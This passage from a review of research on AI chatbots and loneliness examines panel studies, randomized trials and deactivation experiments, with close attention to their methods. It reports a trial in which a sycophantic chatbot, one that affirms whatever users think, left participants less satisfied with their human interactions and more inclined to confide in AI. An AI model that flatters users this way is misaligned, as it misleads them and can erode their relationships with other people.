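People who felt more isolated at one survey used chatbots more for social purposes at the next, and more social use was followed by more isolation. On the broader measure of connection, low connection was also followed by more use, but more use wasn't followed by a significant loss of connection. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first finding held on both measures.

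It is unclear why the second effect held on only one measure. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, which leaves less change for chatbots to explain. A single question about isolation may also pick up a bad few months that a broad measure would miss. The effects on the two measures may also hardly differ. An effect of 0.06 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11 is significant and one of 0.04 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09 isn't, but this doesn't show that the two differ.

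Chance is another possible explanation. If chatbots had no effect, two tests would still give at least one significant result up to 10% of the time. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Researchers who haven't fixed their analysis in advance usually have more than two ways to run it, which raises the risk of a false positive.

The researchers also accounted for major events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. But depression that develops gradually may involve no such event, and it could increase both chatbot use and isolation for several surveys in a row. This kind of confounder made the random-intercept model give misleading results in Sorjonen and colleagues' simulations.

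If both findings are correct, isolation and chatbot use increase each other, but the cycle would probably be weak. Even if each effect were as large as 0.10 SD, someone who became 1 SD more isolated would use chatbots 0.10 SD more four months later and, as a result, be 0.01 SD more isolated four months after that.

A Chinese study points partly the other way. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students three times, about eight weeks apart, and matched the answers of 1,200 of them. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after adjusting for earlier loneliness, but only if they had started with good support from other people. Feeling supported by chatbots was also linked to more anxiety about social situations at the next survey, and that anxiety was linked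 to more loneliness later.

Hu measured how much support students felt they got from chatbots, whereas Folk and Dunn measured how often people used them. Both studies could be right, because someone may use a chatbot often and still report no support from it. Hu also used the simple lagged model, and people who readily feel supported, by anyone or anything, may be less lonely for that reason.

### Character.AI users a year later

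Zhang and colleagues began surveying a group of 1,182 Character.AI users in September 2024, and 439 of them were in the follow-up. All had already used Character.AI for at least a month. The researchers measured well-being as the average of six ratings, including loneliness, life satisfaction and support from others. They measured the intensity of chatbot use as in their earlier survey.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. The argument rests on a chain of links, and the timing of each matters (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

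| Link | When the two were measured | Estimate in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Early use and later use | A year apart | 0.42 (0.32 to 0.51) |
| Early use and later well-being, with later use held constant | A year apart | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) |
| Later use and later well-being | Same survey | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) |
| Later use and time with others in person | Same survey | −0.17 (−0.27 to −0.08) |
| Time with others in person and later well-being | Same survey | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) |

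Only the first two links span the year, and the one between early use and later well-being isn't significant. That link leaves out any harm from continuing to use chatbots. Adding that part (0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03) brings the total to about −0.06, but the added part relies on a link between use and well-being in the same survey. Someone who became unhappy during the year and then turned to Character.AI would also produce that link.

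Zhang and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by estimating each person's use partway through the year as a weighted average of their answers to the two surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. We would expect this if unhappiness leads to use, but it may also be that recent use matters more than use a year earlier. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because nearly all the estimates still include use reported in the second survey.

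The evidence on human contact is weaker still because the first survey had no question about it. The study can show that heavy users spent little time with others at the end, but not that they spent less than before. The question also counted time with coworkers, so anyone who moved to a remote job would have reported less of it.

If displacement does happen, its effect on well-being in this study is tiny. Multiplying the last two estimates in the table gives about 0.02 SD, or roughly 0.03 points on the 7-point scale. By comparison, well-being in the first survey predicted well-being in the second with a coefficient of 0.75.

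Everyone in the study had used a chatbot. The closest thing to a comparison group was 108 people who had stopped by the second survey, whose use the researchers set to zero. The paper says in one place that these people had given up chatbots and in another that they had given up Character.AI. If some had switched to ChatGPT, zero is wrong for them. Leaving the 108 out barely changed the link between chatbot use and in-person time (−0.16) and strengthened the link with well-being from −0.08 to −0.12.

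### Who comes back

Only 37% of Zhang and colleagues' participants returned, mainly because about 60% had stopped using Prolific, where the researchers had found them, and couldn't be contacted. More than 90% of the roughly 480 who could be contacted took part.

The response rate was good, but the people who dropped out weren't typical. Each extra standard deviation of chatbot use at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and each extra standard deviation of well-being lowered them by about 27%. Single people made up 41% of the first sample and 52% of the second. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but much of that drop could be because happier people left. Measuring how far the returning participants changed requires comparing their scores with their own earlier ones.

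People who drop out of a study are sometimes less happy than those who stay. In *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Gratitude and Life Satisfaction*, a study of Chilean workers, 421 of 1,841 people completed all three surveys over six months, and those who completed only the first were less satisfied with life. Researchers therefore can't assume that dropout always biases results in favor of chatbots, or always against them. Zhang and colleagues' results would exaggerate the harm if the heavy users who dropped out were busy and content, but would hide it if those users were in serious trouble. Dropout could have hidden harm in this way in Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial.

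The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term for it to the equations. It works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. For this they used the number of studies each person had completed on Prolific. That number strongly predicted who came back, but people who take many paid surveys may also see their friends less, in which case the correction would introduce a new error.

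Folk and Dunn's panel kept a larger share of its participants. Of the 2,149, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three, so about two-thirds answered often enough for researchers to separate temporary changes in a person from what is usual for that person.

### Adding chatbot questions to national panels

Adding a few questions about chatbot use to existing panels is the quickest way to get better evidence. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Understanding Society in Britain and the LISS panel in the Netherlands had followed people for more than a decade and had asked them about loneliness. Both recruit random samples of households, so they include people who have never used a chatbot and would not join a study about one.

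Each survey should include the question proposed earlier about social use in the past seven days, with the same wording every time. Researchers should also ask regular chatbot users once, while they still remember, which month they started.

Researchers could then run a difference-in-differences analysis, grouping people by the year they started using chatbots. If those who started in 2025 had been growing lonelier since 2022 and the trend continued unchanged, chatbots probably didn't cause it. If their loneliness had been level until 2025 and then rose, the evidence that chatbots contributed would be much stronger. Researchers should compare people who started during a crisis with people who had an equally bad year but didn't turn to a chatbot. Most crises pass, so without this comparison researchers would credit the chatbot with recoveries that would probably have happened anyway.

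These panels are also large enough to find small effects. If 1,000 members start social use in a year and 10,000 don't, and loneliness scores a year apart correlate at 0.7, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 SD. With 100 new users and 1,000 others, the effect would have to be about 0.23 SD for them to have the same chance.

Yearly surveys would still miss effects that fade within weeks. A panel could invite members who have just started using a chatbot, along with similar members who haven't, to answer a few questions every week for two months. The weekly answers would show any quick change in mood or contact, and the yearly surveys would show whether it lasted.

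## Experiments that assign people to talk to a chatbot

Unlike panel studies, randomized trials can deal with a temporary confounder, such as a bad few months, because chance spreads it evenly across the groups. Some trials give a chatbot to only one group, which tests the effect of having one. Others give everyone a chatbot and vary its manner or the topic, which tests only the effect of that difference. Both kinds add chatbot use, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed it.

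### Assigned use and actual use

One of the largest trials took place in France in early 2026. The researchers asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that the chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

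Fréget and colleagues planned to report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average outcome among everyone assigned to talk to a chatbot minus the average among everyone assigned to carry on as usual. This includes people who ignored the instruction, because leaving them out would undo the random assignment.

For example, suppose two groups of 100 people each include 30 lonely people, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If 20 of the lonely people in the chatbot group stop because the daily conversations take too much effort, only 10 of the remaining 80 people, or 12.5%, are lonely. Comparing those 80 with the whole of the other group, where 30% are lonely, would make it look as if the chatbot had cut loneliness by more than half.

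People who ignore the instruction dilute the intention-to-treat effect. If 70% of the chatbot group regularly have personal conversations with a chatbot, and so do 20% of the other group because they already did before the trial, then assignment has changed the behavior of only 50 people in 100. An intention-to-treat effect of 0.04 SD would then mean an effect of 0.08 SD (0.04 ÷ 0.5) on those 50. This calculation assumes that the instruction affected loneliness only through the conversations. It would be wrong if a daily reminder to discuss their feelings made people dwell on being lonely even on days they didn't open the chatbot.

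Researchers therefore need to know how closely participants followed their instructions. Under the French trial's registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), people in both groups privately noted the days on which they had personal conversations with AI and reported the total at the end. Guingrich and Graziano used a stricter check in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which compared Replika with word games. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and a researcher inspected every one. On average, participants did their assigned task 6.6 days a week.

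Some randomized trials don't report an intention-to-treat effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. According to Shi and colleagues, who used data from the same trial, 2,539 people had enrolled. Some of those left out never finished the first survey, but the researchers also excluded people for what they did after assignment, such as skipping too many daily tasks or typing when they were supposed to speak. If one version of the chatbot led its unhappiest users to quit, that version would look better than it was.

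Even a trial that analyzes everyone it can will be missing people who never answer the last survey. Fréget and colleagues planned to use Lee bounds to check whether this dropout could bias their results. If 85% of the chatbot group and 80% of the other group returned, about 5 of every 85 returning chatbot users would not have come back in the other group. Nobody can tell which 5, so researchers calculate the effect once without the loneliest 5 and again without the least lonely 5. The true effect, among people who would have returned either way, should lie between the two results. If both results show more loneliness in the chatbot group, dropout can't explain the finding.

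### The smallest effect a trial can find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial would usually find, where "usually" means 80% of the time. For two equal groups it is about

2.8 × √(2/n) SD

where n is the number of people in each group. The square root is the standard error, which describes how much the difference between the two averages varies by chance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the estimate below the line half the time. A true effect 0.84 standard errors larger clears the line 80% of the time, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

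With 4,000 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2/4,000) = 0.06 SD. This was the target in the French plan, which allowed for a fifth of its 10,000 people to drop out. With 100 people per group, it is 2.8 × √(2/100) = 0.40 SD. To detect an effect of 0.10 SD, which is how much loneliness fell when people gave up AI for two weeks, a trial needs almost 1,600 people per group.

If researchers measure loneliness before the trial, they can adjust for much of the lasting difference between people and detect smaller effects. If the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the minimum detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. A trial with 100 people per group could then detect an effect of 0.28 SD, which is still large for this field.

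The Replika trial ended with 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group. The researchers compared the groups at each survey without adjusting for earlier scores, so with groups this size the minimum detectable effect was about 0.45 SD. They found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but that rules out very little. If Replika had increased loneliness by twice as much as giving up AI reduced it, this trial would probably have missed it.

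Readers can calculate the same limit from any published 95% confidence interval by multiplying its full width by 0.7. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the interval for social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10, a width of 0.12. The trial could therefore have detected a difference of about 0.09 SD between warmer and colder chatbots, which makes its null result much more informative than the Replika trial's.

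Very large trials can detect effects too small to matter. With about 6,200 people per group, a difference as small as 0.035 SD is statistically significant. On the three-question loneliness scale, that is roughly 5 people in 100 moving up one step on one question. The French paper's abstract gives the direction of every effect but no sizes. Its results are good evidence that daily personal conversations did some harm on average, but the harm could be anywhere from trivial to important.

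### Relief after a conversation, loneliness after a month

Short conversations with a chatbot relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this. According to the abstract of the published version, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. When people used a companion over a week, they felt less lonely after each use.

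Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports that the conversations lasted 15 minutes and that their effect on loneliness depended on how the bot behaved. A friendly, empathetic bot reduced loneliness most, a helpful but unfeeling one reduced it slightly, and one that the researchers had made useless didn't reduce it. The result for the useless bot suggests that people weren't just reporting relief to please the researchers.

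Feeling less lonely after each conversation doesn't necessarily make someone less lonely overall. A person might rate their loneliness at 5 out of 10 before talking to a chatbot each evening and 4 afterward, but still start at 5 after a week of these conversations.

Li, Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another new student or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. At the end of the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

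Two more trials used other kinds of chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app for students in which a chatbot called Sunnie talks with users and suggests activities. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever its user thinks. The table lists the trials that lasted at least two weeks.

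| Trial | People | Length | What the groups did | Main social result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 students | 2 weeks | Texted a supportive chatbot, texted a fellow student or kept a journal | Loneliness fell only among those who texted a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Talked to Replika or played word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
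| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults | 3 weeks | Talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none | Sycophantic group 0.20 SD less satisfied with social interactions than neutral group |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults | 4 weeks | Had daily personal conversations with AI or carried on as usual | More loneliness and more dinners alone |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Used ChatGPT by text or one of two voices, on one of three kinds of topic | No significant effect of assigned condition, according to the revised paper |
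| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults | 4 weeks | Talked to a warmer or colder chatbot about emotional or political topics | No difference in social health between warmer and colder chatbots |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 weeks | Used a well-being app or joined a waiting list | Loneliness fell slightly faster with the app |

### What the comparison group was doing

Much of the disagreement in the table may come from the comparison groups. The French trial compared chatbot conversations with ordinary life. The chatbot group had to spend time every day on their feelings, goals and worries, which most people don't do, so the harm might come from the daily self-examination rather than the chatbot. Writing about the same subjects in a diary might have had the same effect.

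The UBC students in the journal group wrote a sentence every day. If daily self-reflection made people 0.05 SD lonelier whether or not AI was involved, the French trial would correctly show that chatbots increase loneliness, and the UBC trial would correctly show no difference between a chatbot and a journal. But writing one sentence a day involves much less reflection than a conversation, and with about 100 students per group, the UBC trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

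The Replika trial compared the chatbot with word games, which take about as much time and also involve typing alone on a screen. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the conversation. But if chatbots displace human contact only by using up ten minutes a day, word games would displace just as much, and the trial would find no difference.

The student app did better partly because its comparison group got nothing. Students on a waiting list know they are missing out, and students with a new app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also tested about a dozen outcomes, and the result for loneliness (p = 0.038) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because most of their measures of well-being improved,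 but expectations could easily improve many self-reported measures at once. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, owns shares in it.

The comparison in the UBC trial may also have favored the human partners. According to Metko, who summarized the study for a research newsletter, the paired students met in person at the start. Some of the benefit of having a human partner may have come from that meeting, or from knowing they might run into each other on campus. 404 Media reports that students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was a person or the chatbot, Sam, so they didn't simply chat less with Sam.

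Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might be more useful to isolated older adults. Without a chatbot, those adults may spend the evening alone, whereas students could talk to a classmate.

A single trial could separate these explanations by assigning people to have personal conversations with a chatbot, discuss neutral subjects with one, keep a diary for the same amount of time, or carry on as usual. The trial would need about 6,300 people, roughly half as many as the French trial, to detect differences of 0.10 SD between any two of the four groups.

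### Topic, product and willingness

Fréget told Osmonbekov that conversations with AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. This fits a result from the British trial, where emotional conversations left people in slightly worse emotional health than political ones did. The revised paper by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effect of topic, but their trial had only about 330 people per topic. Even with a good measure of earlier loneliness, it could easily have missed an effect as small as the British one (0.06 SD).

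Talking about personal matters need not lead to rumination if the chatbot encourages people to interact with others. Sunnie suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these activities, as well as the chats, helped reduce loneliness. If they are right, the trial shows what an app can do by getting people to interact offline, which isn't how most people use ChatGPT.

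The French participants chose their own chatbots, so the result is an average across several products. This makes it realistic but hard to explain. Kirk and colleagues instead controlled the chatbot's manner directly. They used a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behavior in one direction. Adding more of it made the model friendlier, more personal and more inclined to build a relationship, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. People liked a moderately warm chatbot best.

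The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same qualities. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at 28% of the maximum dose, and models had become warmer each year. Other researchers could use such a scale to judge how far a result from one chatbot might apply to another.

Trials also assign chatbots to people who would not choose them, and these people may respond differently. Shi and colleagues ran two experiments that assigned people an AI or a human listener regardless of which they had chosen. Among people who had wanted the AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation about 1.1 points more on a 7-point scale than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human and got the AI did not enjoy it significantly more than people who talked to a human. An automated rating found the AI's messages equally empathetic toward both groups,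 so the difference came from the participants.

The French trial's average therefore combines people who welcomed the conversations with people who had them only because a survey company asked. People who choose such conversations might benefit more than the average participant, or be harmed more if a chatbot they enjoy is more likely to replace a friend. Researchers could find out which is true by asking people before assignment whether they want the chatbot, then reporting the effects separately for each group.

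### What researchers measured, and for how long

In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants had 12 conversations with a chatbot about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those assigned a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those assigned a neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (a difference of −0.03 SD), so measuring only time would have missed the effect on satisfaction.

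The trial may overstate the effect of sycophancy. With about 340 people per group, an estimate has to reach roughly 0.15 SD to be significant, so if sycophancy really lowered satisfaction by 0.10 SD, any trial of this size that detected the drop would overstate it by at least half. The gap of 0.20 SD also compares only two styles of chatbot. The trial included a group without a chatbot, but it can't serve as a baseline because the researchers measured social satisfaction in weekly surveys, and this group answered only the first and last surveys. Sycophancy may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral chatbot, which laid out several sides of a problem, may have raised it.

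The paper's title also refers to human interaction feeling more effortful, a finding from a separate experiment with a single conversation. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). If people act on that second feeling, the chatbot conversation directly displaces one with a friend.

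A trial's length matters because people's reactions to a chatbot change over time. In the British trial, people at first found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people grew sadder each week at the end of their conversations, and more so with the warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. A one-week trial would have measured people's early enthusiasm but missed most of their attachment.

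No trial in the table lasted longer than six weeks, which is probably too short to see friendships change. Keeping people in assigned groups for a year would be difficult, because many in the comparison group would start using chatbots anyway. But researchers could easily send participants another survey a year after a one-month trial ends.

### Minutes that nobody assigned

The best-known result from the trial by Fang and colleagues is a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers randomly assigned only the conversation topic and whether people typed or spoke. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but participants chose how long to spend, and their daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to almost 28.

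The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards. A woman whose partner moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier at the end of the month, and she may also talk to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night instead of 5. Random assignment spreads people like her evenly across the conditions, so comparing speaking with typing is still fair. But people choose how long they talk, so there may be more people like her among the heavy users than among the light users.

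To see how misleading this can be, imagine that the chatbot affects nobody, but 10 of every 100 people in each condition have a month like hers. They use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and end up 8 points lonelier, while everyone else uses it for 5 minutes and doesn't change. Average loneliness is the same in every condition, yet across the whole trial, heavy users are 8 points lonelier than light users.

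The trial does include a weak experimental test of the effect of time spent. People assigned to an expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. The assignment caused this difference, so the comparison isn't open to the same objection. If more minutes made people lonelier, the voice group should have ended up lonelier, and there is no sign that it did. But a difference of less than two minutes a day is too small to reveal much, and a voice may also affect people in other ways.

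The first version of the paper also adjusted for minutes of use and found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed. This adjustment is a mistake of the kind described earlier, because the assigned condition affected how long people used the chatbot. It compares people who typed for an unusually long time with people who spoke for a typical time, and these groups may differ in how much they wanted company.

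The same problem affects a prominent finding of the Replika trial. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had a greater impact on their relationships, and Guingrich and Graziano propose that the chatbot influences social life by seeming human. But the trial didn't assign people to see Replika that way. In the comparison group, people who attributed more of a mind to their word games also reported a greater social impact from them, although the link was weaker and faded after the first week. Word games seem unlikely to have much influence on family life, so some people may simply give high ratings to everything.

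An experiment on heavy use would have to assign how long people talk to a chatbot. Researchers could ask different groups to talk to one for 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day, then compare people by the time they were assigned rather than the time they actually spent.

### Whom people turn to next

Several trials suggest that talking to a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to afterwards. In the two experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of people who had spent five minutes talking to an AI about an emotional experience would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

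Most of that gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared, rather than from chatbots winning people over. Before the conversations, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI wanted it, and their preference hardly changed afterward. Among those assigned to a human, the share who wanted the AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These comparisons are rough because the questions before and after differed slightly. The people who talked to a stranger also rated the stranger as much less judgmental than they had expected.

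The month-long ChatGPT trial gives stronger evidence of a shift toward AI. Shi and colleagues asked the participants before and after whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and allowed them to pick more than one answer:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
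| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The shift appeared only among people who were assigned to discuss their own lives or were free to do so. Because the assignment was random, this is closer to a causal finding than the link between minutes of use and loneliness. The question didn't say the human was a stranger, so participants who stopped choosing "a human" may have been thinking of friends or family.

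The result is weakened by a difference between the groups before the trial began, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment rarely produces a gap that large with about 330 people per group. Excluding people after assignment may have made the groups less alike, for instance if people who disliked confiding in AI were more likely to skip the personal conversations. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the earlier preference, but that wouldn't remove every difference between people who stayed and people who left.

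Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar shift. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those assigned the sycophantic chatbot than those assigned the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. When the researchers let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

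All these results concern what people say they would do, but the UBC trial provides a little evidence of what they actually do. After it ended, the students who had been texting another student were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had been texting Sam. This fits the experiments with strangers, in which a real conversation made people more willing to have another.

Researchers could learn more from any of these trials by asking participants three months later who they told about their last problem, using the questions proposed earlier.

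## Experiments that take chatbots away

To test what happens when people start using chatbots, researchers need people who don't use them yet, and they are getting scarce. The share of American adults who use generative AI rose from 48% in early 2025 to 56% late that year, according to figures cited in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). A deactivation experiment avoids this problem by recruiting regular users and randomly choosing some of them to stop for a while. Researchers ran such trials with Facebook and Instagram before Zhao and colleagues ran theirs with AI assistants. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao, who led the study, says her team chose this design because many trials had already tested what happens when people start, and the team wanted to know about sustained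 use.

### Why stopping isn't the reverse of starting

A deactivation experiment measures how a temporary break affects people who are already in the habit of using a chatbot. Suppose a woman began asking ChatGPT in 2024 for the recipes and travel tips she used to get from her sister. Their weekly calls gradually became monthly, which made her 0.20 SD lonelier. In 2026 she gives up ChatGPT for two weeks, calls her sister twice and feels 0.05 SD less lonely. The break reverses only a quarter of the increase in her loneliness because rebuilding a habit of talking takes longer than two weeks.

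A break can also have effects that a permanent change wouldn't. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary, then analyzed ten participants' diaries. Some put tasks off until the break ended, which nobody could do for a year. Others worked more slowly or put in overtime. They were reluctant to ask people for help because they didn't want to be a burden, but some did ask, and two found the help better than a chatbot's. One participant thought that after a year without AI, people would discuss things with each other more.

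With only ten diaries and no comparison group, the study can't show how common these experiences are. But the diaries suggest that a short break could overstate or understate the effect of living without AI. Postponing work frees up evenings for two weeks, while people who dislike asking for favors may need months to get used to asking.

The results of the French trial and the one by Zhao and colleagues are consistent, but they can't be treated as one effect measured in opposite directions, because the trials changed different kinds of chatbot use. The French participants became lonelier when they added daily chatbot conversations about personal matters. The Americans in the trial by Zhao and colleagues became less lonely when they gave up AI, which they had used mostly for work and errands.

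### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant, spend at least 15 minutes a day on it, have used it for at least a month, and browse mainly with Chrome. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers invited the 1,250 people who qualified, and 625 entered the trial between May and July 2026.

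The researchers grouped people by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomized within those groups. Those assigned to the 14-day break could earn an $80 bonus, and those assigned to the one-day break could earn $5.71. Everyone could also earn up to $22.25 for answering surveys.

Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes messages sent from a phone or another computer.

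The first survey came a week before the break. Four more followed during it, about three or four days apart, and each included the UCLA loneliness scale. Eleven short daily surveys asked participants about their mood, how long they had worked and socialized, and how many people they had interacted with.

People on the long break became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Their working time, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

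Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD (p = 0.02). This estimate is too imprecise to show that the benefit had grown from 0.10 SD. The later gap may come from continuing to use AI less, rather than from a lasting effect of the two-week break itself, because ChatGPT use was still below its earlier level among the 172 people in the two-week group who shared their records.

OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. The result does not reflect well on its product.

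### When more people drop out of one group

According to Dolan, the researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to keep dropout similar in both groups, but the one-day group still had a higher dropout rate. In the two-week group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the one-day group. The $80 bonus probably kept people interested.

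This could create a false effect. For example, a man in the one-day group might meet someone in the second week, start going out every night and stop answering surveys. In the two-week group, the same man might have stayed for the money and reported feeling less lonely. If many participants were like him, the one-day group would look lonelier than it really was.

Zhao and colleagues used a statistical model to handle the missing answers and gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts. Neither method can account for a romance that a man began after his last survey.

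Lee bounds, the method planned for the French trial, show how much damage such cases could do. The economist David Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed them to study an American job training program, because researchers could observe wages only for people who had found work. The main text of the AI trial gives no such bounds, but its published figures allow a rough calculation:

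1. The gap in completion is 85.9 − 74.3, or about 11.7 percentage points before rounding.
2. As a share of those who finished in the two-week group, that is 11.7 ÷ 85.9 = 13.6%, or about 36 of the 263 people. These are the extra people, who would have dropped out if they had been in the one-day group.
3. Removing the 36 loneliest gives one extreme, and removing the 36 least lonely gives the other.

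If loneliness follows a bell curve, removing 13.6% of people from one end shifts the average by 0.25 SD. The effect of the break therefore lies between a 0.35 SD fall in loneliness and a 0.15 SD rise, before allowing for chance.

Researchers can narrow this range by removing people separately within groups that started out equally lonely. If loneliness before and after the break had a correlation of 0.8, the range would run from a fall of 0.25 SD to a rise of 0.05 SD. With a correlation of 0.9, the range would be from a fall of 0.21 SD to a rise of 0.01 SD, so in the worst case dropout alone could just about explain the result. Semenova's *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) extends this method to many characteristics at once.

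The worst case is unlikely, though. The World Bank's *Lee Bounds in Practice* advises researchers to consider how plausible each extreme is. For dropout to explain the whole effect, the 36 extra people would have to end up 0.74 SD less lonely than the rest of their group (0.10 ÷ 0.136), despite starting out equally lonely. That would be a very large difference to develop in three weeks. A difference half as large is more plausible and would explain half of the effect.

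Lee bounds also assume that the longer break never made anyone drop out. Some people probably did quit because two weeks without AI was too hard, and they would have stayed in the study if they had been assigned to the one-day group. Bounds that make no assumption about who drops out are usually too wide to be useful. In Lee's study of job training, they ran from a 75% fall in wages to an 80% rise.

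### Broken rules and hidden use

Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. The main analysis rightly included those who didn't. If people who broke the rules got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.10 ÷ 0.81 = 0.12 SD. But because a single message counted as a violation, many of those who broke the rules may still have used AI much less than usual.

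The researchers could see ChatGPT use on any device, as long as people stayed in the same account. They could block Gemini or Claude only in Chrome, so they relied on people to admit using those apps on a phone, even though anyone who admitted it lost the bonus. Most people could easily have used another assistant. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, American users of generative AI used 2.6 different products on average, and 55% used Gemini.

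Hidden use would most likely make the measured effect too small. It also means that the trial can't establish what complete abstinence does.

### Guessing the purpose

People know when they have given up AI. If they expect a break from technology to improve their social lives, they may report less loneliness or make more of an effort to see friends. The one-day break for everyone in the trial was meant to disguise its purpose. This helps at the beginning, but by the second week one group has gone ten days without ChatGPT while the other is using it as usual. Daily questions about socializing also make the purpose much easier to guess.

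It is somewhat reassuring that participants didn't also report better moods or more satisfaction with life, as they probably would have if they had been trying to please the researchers or had believed that a break would do them good. But participants who expected the break to affect only their social lives would have produced exactly the results that Zhao and colleagues found.

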